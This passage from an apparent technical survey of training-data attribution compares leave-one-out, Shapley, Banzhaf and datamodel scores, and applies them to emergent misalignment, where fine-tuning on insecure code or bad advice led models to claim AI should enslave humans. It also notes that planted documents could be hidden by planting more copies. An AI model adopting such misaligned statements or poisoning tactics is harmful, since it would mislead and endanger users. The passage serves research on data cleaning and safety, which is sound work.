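Wettig and colleagues instead had a large language model label web pages by 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing, and trained small classifiers to copy its labels across the sample. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) similarly labels every document in a 24-trillion-token dataset by topic, format, complexity and quality. A developer can extract all the medical documents from the dataset with a simple database query.

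The common alternative is to turn each document into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and cluster the vectors. Wettig and colleagues found that 24 clusters matched their topics much better than their formats. Agreement was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for format, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and it hardly changed with 576 clusters. Embedding clusters should therefore group paraphrases of a claim but scatter documents that share only a tone or a way of responding.

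A topic's scores also depend on which behaviour score is used. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used a TracIn-style method on a model's pretraining data. When the behaviour score was the loss on text about books or hobbies, science and technology examples were overrepresented among the lowest influence scores early in training.

**Near-duplicates.** A program can find exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint of each text, and near copies by counting the short runs of words that two texts share. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word document alters 5 of its 196 five-word runs, so 95% of the runs found in either version appear in both. Two versions may share almost no runs if every sentence is rewritten. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, but they keep one copy of each document. In version A, that copy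 would still teach the advice, so the developer has to delete it too.

**Gradients and activations.** Documents with similar gradients push the model's parameters in similar directions, whatever words they use. In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) grouped training examples at random, by raw features, by internal representations, and by gradients at the model's last hidden layer. They then removed the highest-scoring groups and retrained the model. Removing gradient clusters generally reduced accuracy the most. In the top-scoring random groups of 64, about half of the members had scores of the opposite sign, whereas the scores in the top gradient cluster all had the same sign.

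Removing gradient clusters did about as much damage as removing the same number of individually ranked examples, so the benefit of clustering was mainly speed. Ley and colleagues' group score for influence functions is still the sum of the members' scores, so it cannot account for redundancy within a group.

In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) looked for gradient directions that training examples share, without choosing a behaviour first. Rosser fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples and broke each example's gradient into a few of 500 recurring directions. The clearest directions corresponded to types of task, such as arithmetic, correcting grammar or answering yes or no, rather than to subjects. Shifting the model's parameters along one of the directions raised its use of bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and shifting them the opposite way cut it to zero.

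This suggests that gradients can group documents by a way of responding, which clustering by topic tends to miss. But a false medical claim might then share a direction with every other short factual answer. Only 43 of the 500 directions had examples whose gradients were even modestly similar, and Rosser describes most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures. The experiment also did not test whether removing the examples behind a direction would remove the behaviour.

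Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, used a related approach on pretraining data. They briefly trained a model on pairs of documents and recorded how much its loss on a reference task fell. They then trained a text encoder to predict this drop and clustered documents by the encoder's vectors. These clusters grouped documents of similar influence better than clusters based on ordinary embeddings did, but using them to select data raised the average benchmark score only from 0.233 to 0.235.

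The encoder was good at predicting when similar documents would make one another less useful, but worse at identifying documents that help each other, such as a definition of the greatest common divisor and an exercise that relied on it. If a harmful capability depends on such complementary documents, clustering by similarity may separate them.

When a trait is thinly spread, it may be better to look for the parts of documents that teach it than for whole documents. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third but raised the model's perplexity by 21%. The researchers then identified toxic tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 2% of the text, and penalised the model for learning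 them during pretraining. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, and fluency stayed close to normal.

### Measuring how densely the corpus covers a question

All these methods draw a boundary around a group. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, avoid this by dropping the assumption that only a small set of documents matters to each answer. They measure how much text in the whole corpus lies close to a question. If $q$ is the question's embedding and $X$ is the set of embeddings of the training texts, the density is

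$$\frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} K_h(x, q).$$

The kernel $K_h$ is largest when $x$ equals $q$ and shrinks as the distance $d$ between the two vectors grows. A common choice is $K_h = e^{-d^2/2h^2}$. Every copy of a document adds the same amount to the sum, so redundancy raises the density, although it lowers leave-one-out effects.

The bandwidth $h$ determines what counts as close. For vectors of length 1, a paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the question contributes 67% as much as an exact copy when $h = 0.5$, but practically nothing when $h = 0.1$.

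Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the idea by leaking exam questions into fine-tuning data. They chose 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They added up to three paraphrases of each question, and sometimes an exact copy, to a training set of about 100,000 examples. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model became more accurate on the leaked questions as they added more versions. Density also rose and reliably predicted accuracy, though computing it required neither the model's outputs nor the correct answers. When the training set included exact copies, density separated the leaked questions from the others almost completely.

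The results were weaker for pretraining. The experiment used a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, a large public corpus, which was split into 3.5 billion short passages. The model's perplexity was slightly lower on passages from the corpus whose nearest 1,000 neighbours were denser. When density was measured against a random sample of passages instead, perplexity rose with density. Density did not predict the model's perplexity on MMLU questions, and only slightly predicted its perplexity on the correct answers.

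The fine-tuning experiment changed the data deliberately, so it shows that adding relevant text improved the answers. The pretraining results are only correlations, and passages near a question may simply cover a subject that is easy for the model. Density also cannot identify which passages to remove. The nearest neighbours are natural candidates, but they may be poor ones for a trait such as a deferential tone, because the embeddings mostly reflect a passage's subject.

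## Averaging a document's effect over many training sets

To group documents, a developer has to guess which ones belong together. They can avoid guessing by measuring a document's effect while varying which other documents are in the training set. In version A of the ten-document example, a document matters only when the other nine are absent, so its effect will show up in a score that also includes training sets without those nine.

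In this section, $B(S)$ is the rate of harmful answers from a model trained on the set of documents $S$. The marginal contribution of a document $z$ to that set is

$$\Delta_z(S) = B(S \cup \{z\}) - B(S).$$

The leave-one-out effect is the marginal contribution to one particular set, the whole rest of the corpus, with the sign reversed because it measures a removal. Other scores average the same quantity over many sets. If the weights depend only on how many documents a set contains, game theorists call the average a semivalue. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, write it as

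$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{c=0}^{n-1} \alpha_c\, \bar\Delta_z(c),$$

where $n$ is the number of documents, $\bar\Delta_z(c)$ is the average marginal contribution of $z$ over all sets of $c$ other documents, and the weights $\alpha_c$ add up to 1.

| Score | Weight $\alpha_c$ on sets of $c$ other documents |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $c = n-1$, otherwise 0 |
| Shapley | $1/n$ for every $c$ |
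| Banzhaf | $\binom{n-1}{c} / 2^{\,n-1}$ |
| Each other document present with probability $p$ | $\binom{n-1}{c}\, p^c (1-p)^{n-1-c}$ |

Irrelevant documents such as the bread recipe do not affect these scores in the ten-document example, so we can set $n = 10$. $\bar\Delta_z(c)$ is 1 at $c = 0$ in version A and at $c = 2$ in version B, and 0 at every other size. Each document's Shapley value is therefore $1/10$ in both versions. Its Banzhaf value is $1/512$ in version A and $36/512$ in version B, because 36 of the 512 possible sets of the other nine documents have exactly two members.

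### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised his value in 1953 to divide a reward fairly among people who had earned it together. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data under the name Data Shapley. Written out in full, the value of document $z$ in a corpus $D$ is

$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \Delta_z(S).$$

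Equivalently, one can put the documents in a random order, add them to the training set one at a time, retrain after each addition, and credit each document with the change it causes. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. In version A, the credit always goes to whichever of the ten documents comes first, and in version B to whichever comes third. Each document is equally likely to be in that position, so each has a Shapley value of $1/10$.

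The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies four axioms:

- Null player: a document that never changes the behaviour score, whatever else is in the training set, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two documents that always make the same contribution get the same value.
- Linearity: if the behaviour score is a sum of separate scores, a document's value is the sum of its values for each of them.
- Efficiency: the values of all documents add up to $B(D) - B(\emptyset)$, the difference between training on everything and training on nothing.

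These axioms are enough to determine the values in the example without any averaging. The recipe gets zero, and the ten documents split the total of 1 equally, so each gets 0.1. Linearity is useful when a developer measures harm over many questions, because the values for separate questions can be added.

The Banzhaf value also satisfies the first three axioms, so Ghorbani and Zou overstate the case when they present those axioms as enough to fix the formula up to a constant. Efficiency singles out the Shapley value, but Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, report doubts about whether machine learning needs it, since a developer who only wants a ranking doesn't care what the scores add up to.

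Efficiency makes the scores easy to interpret as shares of the whole behaviour, unlike the degrees of responsibility in version B, which added up to $10/8$. But each document's Shapley value is $1/10$ in both versions, even though a developer has to remove all ten documents in version A and only eight in version B.

### Why small training sets reveal redundant documents

If each other document is present with probability $p$, a document's average contribution is $(1-p)^9$ in version A and $36\,p^2(1-p)^7$ in version B.

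| $p$ | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.000000001 | 0.000003 |

With $p = 0.5$ this is the Banzhaf value, and as $p$ approaches 1 it approaches the leave-one-out effect. Averaging over $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, since both expressions integrate to $1/10$.

Redundant documents are therefore easiest to detect in small training sets, where a document often has no substitute. In version A, using random tenths of the corpus instead of random halves multiplies a document's average contribution by almost 200. But the sets can also be too small. At $p = 0.01$, a training set rarely contains the two other documents that version B requires. If a behaviour needs $t$ documents and the corpus contains $m$ that teach it, the average contribution is largest at $p = (t-1)/(m-1)$, which is $2/9$ in version B.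 A developer who knows neither $t$ nor $m$ would have to try several values of $p$.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, found the same effect in image classifiers. A datamodel is a linear model that predicts a behaviour score from which training examples were present:

$$g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{z \in S} \theta_z.$$

To fit it, they trained many classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10, each containing a fixed fraction of the pictures, and recorded the classifiers' margins on each test picture. They then chose the weights $\theta_z$ that best predicted those margins. For one test picture, a set of near-duplicates received the largest weights when each subset held a tenth of the data, but not when each held half. For some other test pictures, similar training pictures were among the largest weights only when each subset held half the data. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that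 small subsets reveal relationships driven by large groups of examples, and large subsets reveal those driven by small groups, which fits the arithmetic above.

Saunshi and colleagues prove that if each document enters the training set independently with probability $p$, the best-fitting weight $\theta_z$ is exactly the average marginal contribution of $z$ at that $p$. They also show that penalising weights by their absolute size, as Ilyas and colleagues do, moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, and that weights smaller than this amount become exactly zero. The penalty helps to remove noise, but it may also set the weights of a large group of redundant documents to zero, because each of those weights is small.

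The datamodels' predictions for new random subsets of the same size had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of retrained classifiers. For about half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training pictures, chosen with the help of the weights, was enough to make retrained classifiers get the answer wrong.

Still, a sum of weights can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing a whole redundant group. In version A, the ten weights add up to 3.9 at $p = 0.1$ and to 0.02 at $p = 0.5$, while removing all ten documents from the full corpus lowers the harmful rate by exactly 1. The weights at $p = 0.1$ are good for finding the ten documents but not for predicting the result of removing them.

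Small training sets also produce models that differ from the one trained on the full set. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that label a point by a vote among its five nearest training points. When they added randomly labelled points far from the test points, the Shapley values of the original points fell by more than 25% in total, but their Banzhaf values did not change. In a tiny training set, even distant points are among the nearest five, and the Shapley value gives every set size equal weight. Similarly, a language model trained on a hundredth of its corpus may be too weak to show the behaviour, and the documents that affect it most may be those that teach basic grammar.

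### The number of training runs

Computing a Shapley or Banzhaf value exactly requires training a model on every possible subset of the documents. For ten documents that is 1,024 models, and for a thousand documents the number has 302 digits, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of the documents. A single order can take as many training runs as there are documents, but they stop once the score is close to its value on the full corpus and give every later document zero for that order. In version A, this would avoid most of the training runs and introduce no error, because the score doesn't change after the first of the ten documents is added.

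Wang and Jia estimate the Banzhaf value with fewer models. They train each model on a random subset in which every document has an even chance of appearing. A document's estimate is the average score of the models trained on it minus the average score of the others. Every model contributes to every document's estimate, so the number of models needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. The same difference works for any other inclusion probability $p$, but Wang and Jia prove that no way of sampling subsets makes it equal to the Shapley value.

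Even with this sharing, the method needs many training runs. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on half of CIFAR-10 each, and 1.5 million on a tenth each. This was feasible because training a classifier on half the data took 17 seconds. If fine-tuning a language model took an hour, 300,000 runs on one machine would take 34 years.

Redundancy further increases the number of runs needed, because each document's Shapley value shrinks as the group grows. In version A with $m$ documents instead of ten, each has a Shapley value of $1/m$. With a thousand documents, that is a tenth of a percentage point, and detecting it at the noise level assumed earlier takes at least 7,200 runs of each kind. With ten thousand documents, it would take a hundred times as many.

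The Banzhaf value shrinks much faster, to $1/2^{m-1}$. With 20 documents, each has a Shapley value of 0.05 but a Banzhaf value of about 0.000002, which would take roughly two billion runs of each kind to detect.

The Banzhaf value is otherwise more stable than the Shapley value. Wang and Jia estimated the values of 20 CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seeds used in training. The average rank correlation between the five results was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. They also proved that the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise of any semivalue before two documents swap places in the ranking.

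Their proof covers only pairs of documents whose average contributions differ by some minimum amount at every size of training set. Redundant documents don't meet this condition. In version A, neither one of the ten documents nor the bread recipe contributes anything to a set that already contains another of the ten, so the proof doesn't cover this comparison, which is the one a developer most needs.

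When Zhang and colleagues duplicated a small dataset, every leave-one-out value became zero, but most of the Shapley and Banzhaf values that had been nonzero stayed nonzero. They also found that when many training points of the right class surrounded a test point, the Banzhaf values of those neighbours were close to zero. Averaging works less well for large groups because a document's single duplicate is absent from half of the training sets, while a large group of substitutes is almost never entirely absent.

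### Rankings that ignore overlap

Even good scores for individual documents are not a good way to choose a set of them. In the model of Bai and Zhi, each group teaches one thing, and any one of its documents is enough to teach it. The Shapley value of a document in group $j$ is then $\rho_j / m_j$, where $\rho_j$ is the penalty for missing the group and $m_j$ is the number of documents in it. If all groups have the same size and penalty, all documents tie, so taking the top $k$ is no better than picking $k$ at random.

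For $r$ groups of $m$ documents each, the expected number of groups that such a list covers is

$$r\left(1 - \binom{(r-1)m}{k} \Big/ \binom{rm}{k}\right).$$

With ten groups of ten documents and $k = 10$, the list covers about 6.7 groups on average and misses the other 3.3, however precisely the developer has measured the Shapley values. A procedure that recalculates each document's contribution after every choice covers all ten.

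In practice, Shapley rankings can do worse than random selection, for the same reason as leave-one-out rankings. Bai and Zhi used an exact Shapley method for nearest-neighbour classifiers to choose ten training pictures from CIFAR-10. On average, these pictures covered 5.3 of the dataset's ten classes, and a classifier trained on them was right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for random pictures. When they took the highest-valued picture from each class, accuracy rose to 68%.

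A developer who wants to remove data has the opposite problem. Suppose that ten groups of ten documents each teach a different harmful claim, and the behaviour score is the harmful rate over all ten claims. All 100 documents have the same Shapley value. Removing ten at random would almost certainly leave at least one from every group, so the model would still learn all ten claims, whereas removing all ten from one group would stop it from learning that group's claim. If the claims are known, the developer can avoid this problem by calculating Shapley values separately for each claim.

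The ranking is more useful when groups differ. Since $\rho_j / m_j$ is the effect of removing a whole group divided by its number of documents, a Shapley ranking starts with the groups that yield the largest reduction per document removed. This holds only if the developer removes each group completely.

### How copying shifts credit

Much of the research on these scores concerns markets that pay people for their data, where copying is a way to cheat. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example of two sellers with identical data, who each receive half of the payment under the Shapley value. If one of them submits a second copy, that seller's share rises to two thirds, although the buyer gains nothing.

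Han and colleagues work out the general case for data with diminishing returns, assuming that a copy adds nothing to a set that already holds the original or another copy. Copying never lowers the owner's total Shapley value. After $k$ copies, the owner's total Banzhaf value is $(k+1)/2^k$ times its original value, so the first copy leaves it unchanged and each later copy lowers it.

Suppose the ten documents in version A come from ten different websites, and one of those sites publishes nine more copies of its document.

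| | Before copying | After nine copies |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each document | 0.100 | 0.053 |
| Shapley value of the site | 0.100 | 0.526 |
| Banzhaf value of each document | 0.0020 | 0.000004 |
| Banzhaf value of the site | 0.0020 | 0.00004 |

A market designer might prefer the Banzhaf value because it removes the incentive to copy. The same property is a drawback for a developer looking for planted documents, since an attacker could hide them by planting more. The site's total Shapley value rises with each copy, but the value of each document falls, so the developer has to add up values by source to notice the rise.

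Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, object to giving copies any credit that belongs to the original. They prove that if someone duplicates an entire dataset, the originals together get half of the total value and the copies get the other half. They instead drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which all the originals come before all the copies, so a copy gets credit only for what it adds to the complete set of originals.

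If one of the ten documents in version A is the original and the other nine are copies, the original gets a value of 1 and the copies get 0. This may be a fair way to pay the author, but removing the original leaves nine copies that teach the same advice. The result is odder in version B, where the original always comes first and the third document produces the effect, so the original gets 0 and each copy gets $1/9$.

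The method also requires the developer to know which documents are copies. It may suit the stages of training better, because their order is known. Zheng and colleagues propose it for data that arrives over time, with earlier data always placed first. Applied to a language model, it would credit fine-tuning examples only with what they add to pretraining, so those examples would get no credit if pretraining had already taught the whole behaviour.

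### Groups as single players

A player in the Shapley formula can be a group of documents. Ghorbani and Zou treated each of 22 British health centres as one player that supplied patient records. One centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They suggest that its patients differed from the general population, because age distinguished the sick from the healthy at other centres but not at this one.

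Valuing groups also helps when a grouping method has split the ten documents into two groups of five, each with a leave-group-out effect of zero. Each group's Shapley value is $1/2$ in both versions, because the model learns the advice from whichever group comes first in the order. Calculating these values takes only four models, one trained with neither group, two with one group each, and one with both. With eight sources, as in Isonuma and Titov's experiment, it would take 256 models.

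But the choice of groups affects the credit. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) describe two providers whose data is useful only in combination, so each has a Shapley value of $1/2$. If one provider splits its data between two accounts and the data from all three accounts is necessary, each account gets $1/3$ and that provider's total rises to $2/3$. They prove that no method can give every account its exact Shapley value and also stop providers from gaining by splitting. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) propose a group score that splitting cannot inflate, but Burnat and Davidson point out that it assumes the data stays fixed, so it doesn't cover newly made copies.

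Burnat and Davidson's method links any two items that a hash, an embedding or a record of origin identifies as the same. Each connected cluster then counts as one player in the Shapley calculation, and a single representative can replace its copies during training. They tested the method on synthetic classification tasks in which providers submitted duplicates and near-duplicates under several names. The ordinary Shapley value paid these providers 1.74 times what they would have received for honest submissions, compared with 0.96 times when clusters were the players.

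In version A, a cluster containing all ten documents would have a value of 1 and would stand out far more clearly than ten documents with values of $1/10$. This result depends on how the documents are linked. Burnat and Davidson note that similarity between examples is uninformative when a provider splits its data into parts that do not resemble one another. Similarity would also fail to link documents that share only a deferential tone.

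### Scores from a single training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing credit within each step of one run. Each step updates the model on a small batch of documents, and they calculate how much the loss on a chosen text would have changed if only some of the batch had contributed to the update. They use these changes to calculate each document's Shapley value for that step, then add up the values over the whole run.

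The calculation is quick because a single step changes the parameters very little, so a simple approximation of the loss is accurate. With a straight-line approximation, each document's value at step $t$ is

$$-\eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the step and $\ell$ is the loss on the chosen text. A negative value means that the document lowered this loss. The formula is the same as an idealised version of TracIn, so it adds up gradient products and takes no account of overlap between documents. A more accurate version includes an interaction term like the one for groups, but only between documents in the same batch.

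Wang and colleagues suggest that this term reduces the credit of a document with many copies in the training set. The term can do this directly only when the copies share a batch. If the ten documents are scattered among a million and each batch holds a thousand, a given document has less than a 1% chance of sharing its batch with any of the other nine.

Copies in different batches affect one another indirectly, through what the model has already learned. Suppose that, in version A, one step on a document is enough to teach the advice. The first of the ten that the model trains on then gets all the credit. One run is therefore like one random order in the Shapley calculation, and only an average over many shuffled runs would give each document $1/10$. The score correctly describes what happened in that run, but if the developer removed the document with all the credit and retrained, the model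 would learn the advice from the next of the ten.

In exchange, the method is fast enough for pretraining. Training GPT2-small on the Pile took about as long with the simple version as without it, and about twice as long with the more accurate one. To test the method, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite a training document, then ranked about 320,000 training documents by their contribution to the rewritten text. When the rewrite kept only the topic, the more accurate version ranked the original about 142nd on average and the simple version about 146th, so the interaction term made little difference there. An influence function ranked the original 292nd, and BM25 ranked it roughly 21,000th.

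They also scored the documents in a sample of the Pile by their effect on held-out text, removed the roughly 16% that had raised the loss, and retrained the model. The retrained model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't test whether the method can find many documents that teach the same thing.

The developer has to choose the behaviour before training starts, which is difficult if the behaviour is unexpected. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores afterwards. Their fast calculation also assumes plain gradient descent rather than Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each update. They say that using gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam works in practice.

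*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work in another way, by calculating each document's value for a given prediction using only the training points that can affect that prediction (its support set). For a nearest-neighbour classifier, these are the nearby points. Yang and colleagues prove that leaving out the other points causes an error of at most half their total influence on the document's marginal contribution. They also prove that any exact method must train a model on every distinct subset that matters to at least one prediction, and they give an algorithm that trains on each of these subsets exactly once.

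In the ten-document example, the support set would be all ten documents, and training 1,024 models would give exact values. But the developer would already have to know which documents to include. In version A, if the support set contained only five of the ten, each of those five would get a value of $1/5$ and the other five would get 0. Removing the five with positive values would then change nothing. Yang and colleagues tested the method on nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines, decision trees and graph networks, and warn that not every type of model has this local structure. In a language model, every document updates the same parameters, so it is hard to justify excluding most of the corpus in advance.

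A nearest-neighbour classifier can also replace the original model. Zhang and colleagues calculate its Banzhaf values exactly without retraining, in time proportional to the number of training points when all neighbours have an equal vote. But these values describe how the classifier uses the data, and a language model trained on the same data may depend on different documents.

### The scores compared

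The table gives each score for one of the ten documents, except in the leave-group-out row, which is for all ten together. Positive numbers mean the documents raise the rate of harmful answers.

| Score | Version A | Version B | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | At least one retraining per document, and many more if training is noisy | What would change if this document alone were missing? |
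| Influence function | 0 | 0 | No retraining, but a gradient for every document | What would a small change in this document's weight do to the trained model? |
| Leave-group-out | 1 | 1 | At least one retraining per group, once the group is known | What would change if the whole group were missing? |
| Shapley | 0.10 | 0.10 | Up to one retraining per document for every sampled order | What share of the behaviour belongs to this document? |
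| Banzhaf | 0.002 | 0.07 | Many models trained on random halves, shared by all documents | What does this document add to a random half of the others? |
| Datamodel, $p = 0.1$ | 0.39 | 0.17 | Many models trained on random tenths, shared by all documents | What does this document add to a random tenth of the others? |

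## Removing harmful fine-tuning examples and retraining

Repeating a fine-tuning run a few dozen times is enough for a retraining test. Many developers can do this, but few can train hundreds of thousands of language models to estimate Shapley values. Emergent misalignment, in which narrowly harmful examples produce broadly harmful behaviour, is a hard case for the test because thousands of examples teach much the same thing.

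### Emergent misalignment as a test of redundancy

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, for instance asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 instead.

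The same answers did not produce similar misalignment when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for flawed code, for instance for teaching, so the code alone does not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suspect that the assistant's apparent intent makes the difference. A developer who grouped examples by near-duplicate answers would therefore mix examples that teach the behaviour with examples that don't.

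Datasets of bad advice are useful for testing redundancy because every example is bad. If the behaviour persists after a developer removes some examples, the remaining ones could have taught it. The models also rarely misbehave before this fine-tuning.

A leading explanation for why examples about different subjects can substitute for one another is that they all strengthen a harmful persona the model learned in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal "toxic persona" feature whose activity rises when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data is incorrect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and 17% to 35% of the models' answers became misaligned. When they artificially strengthened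 a single feature in a model fine-tuned on good advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose to 62%.

If bad examples on different topics all strengthen the same few features, removing the examples on one topic may achieve little. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics strengthened its effect, though only in one model at one scale. A developer who removed all the bad medical advice from such a mix could still end up with a misaligned model because of the bad legal advice that remained.

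*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical (2026)* disputes the persona explanation. It reports that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions whose internal representations were closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. It also reports finding no general direction of misalignment that transferred between models. If it is right, examples should substitute for one another mainly when they are close to the same questions, and grouping them by topic would make more sense.

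### How few examples are enough

Paulo and colleagues' career-advice experiment shows how much of a dataset can be redundant. They trained OLMo 3 7B for one pass over the data, with 12 runs for each filtering condition, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three data orders.

| Training set | Examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 5,900 | About 45% |
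| Random 20% removed | 4,720 | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% removed | 4,720 | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% removed | 4,720 | Almost 55% |
| Random 5% only | 295 | Slightly above 45% |
| Most influential 5% only | 295 | Up to 60% |
| Least influential 5% only | 295 | About 20% |

A random 5% of the examples (295 of 5,900) taught the behaviour at least as well as the full set, so removing a random fifth could hardly have helped. In terms of version B, at most a few hundred examples are enough to teach the behaviour, and the dataset contains thousands. A filter that caught a random 95% of the bad examples would leave the rate of harmful answers about the same. This dataset had no harmless examples, which in an ordinary fine-tuning set might dilute the bad ones that remain.

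A single pass over 1% of the examples, or 59, produced little misalignment, but with batches of 16 that is only about four updates to the model. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% brought the misalignment rate most of the way to that of the full dataset, while the least influential 1% barely raised it.

The rate also fell slightly as more examples were added to a random 5%, so once a few hundred bad examples were present, adding another reduced it slightly on average. Perhaps longer training makes the model associate the bad advice more closely with careers, but nobody has tested this.

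Careful ranking helped, but it did not remove all the misalignment. Removing the 5,605 examples with the highest influence scores left only the least influential 5% for retraining, and the retrained model still gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time.

### Why the choice of examples still matters

It matters which fifth of the examples a developer removes, so the examples are not interchangeable. This may be because the rate depends mostly on the average strength of the examples and hardly on their number. Removing a random fifth leaves the average unchanged, removing the strongest fifth lowers it, and removing the weakest fifth raises it.

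Suppose the rate simply equals this average. The fall from 45% to 40% then implies a strength of 65% for the most influential fifth, since

$$\frac{65 + 4 \times 40}{5} = 45.$$

By the same arithmetic, the rise to 55% implies that the least influential fifth has a strength of only 5%. Paulo and colleagues also trained models on separate tenths of the ranking. The top tenth produced a rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, roughly as the average predicts. But the bottom tenth produced a rate only about 20 points below that of a random tenth, so the weakest examples do far more harm on their own than a strength of 5% suggests. They apparently matter less when stronger examples are present.

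A sum of influence scores cannot represent this pattern. If every example promotes harm when the model trains on it alone, adding those effects predicts that removing any fifth will reduce harm, but removing the weakest fifth increased it. The ranking can still be useful, and misalignment declined across the full range of tenths, though not at every step. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not show how particular kinds of example interact.

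Some of the difference comes from how well the model learns the narrow task. After training on the full dataset, it gave bad advice about 95% of the time within the training domain. After training on the least influential fifth alone, it did so just under 80% of the time.

It is unclear what distinguishes the influential examples. One of the highest-ranked was an answer telling a paralegal who wanted to work in software to study outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting, while one of the lowest-ranked recommended a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. When a language model rated the examples, influence correlated moderately with how wrong and how overconfident the advice was. But selecting examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence did. An example's length and training loss were of little use.

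The classifier WildGuard rated all the advice as unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its confidence. Removing the top fifth of this ranking did not significantly change the rate of misalignment. They then trained on an equal mix of good and bad advice, which WildGuard separated almost perfectly. Its AUC, the chance that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one, was 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. But removing EK-FAC's top fifth reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's, even though EK-FAC's contained fewer bad examples. As with facts, the texts that show a behaviour most clearly are not always the ones that most affect whether a model learns it.

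Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. The form of an example, or its machine-written phrasing, evidently matters as well as its subject. Results from bad-advice datasets, which language models wrote in a fairly uniform style, may therefore overstate how redundant human-written text is.

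The most influential examples also vary between models. When Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with different random seeds, the influence scores had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for a similar dataset of automotive advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Rankings from Qwen or Llama models still helped to filter OLMo's data, but less than OLMo's own ranking did. Ranking the data again for each new model would therefore work best.

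### Tracing a direction instead of an answer

An influence function traces the particular answers that a researcher chooses, including wording that has nothing to do with the harm. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead trace a direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The direction might correspond to "evil" or flattering responses. Let $a(x, \theta)$ be the activations at one layer for a text $x$, and let $v$ be the direction. The behaviour score becomes

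$$B(\theta) = v^\top a(x, \theta),$$

which measures how active the concept is when the model processes $x$. The rest of the influence function stays the same. The text $x$ still has to come from somewhere, and they used the fine-tuned model's own responses that scored highest for the trait.

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignoring how activations depend on the parameters gives a much simpler score. With a further approximation, it becomes the projection difference,

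$$v^\top \big[\, a(\text{training answer}) - a(\text{model's own answer}) \,\big].$$

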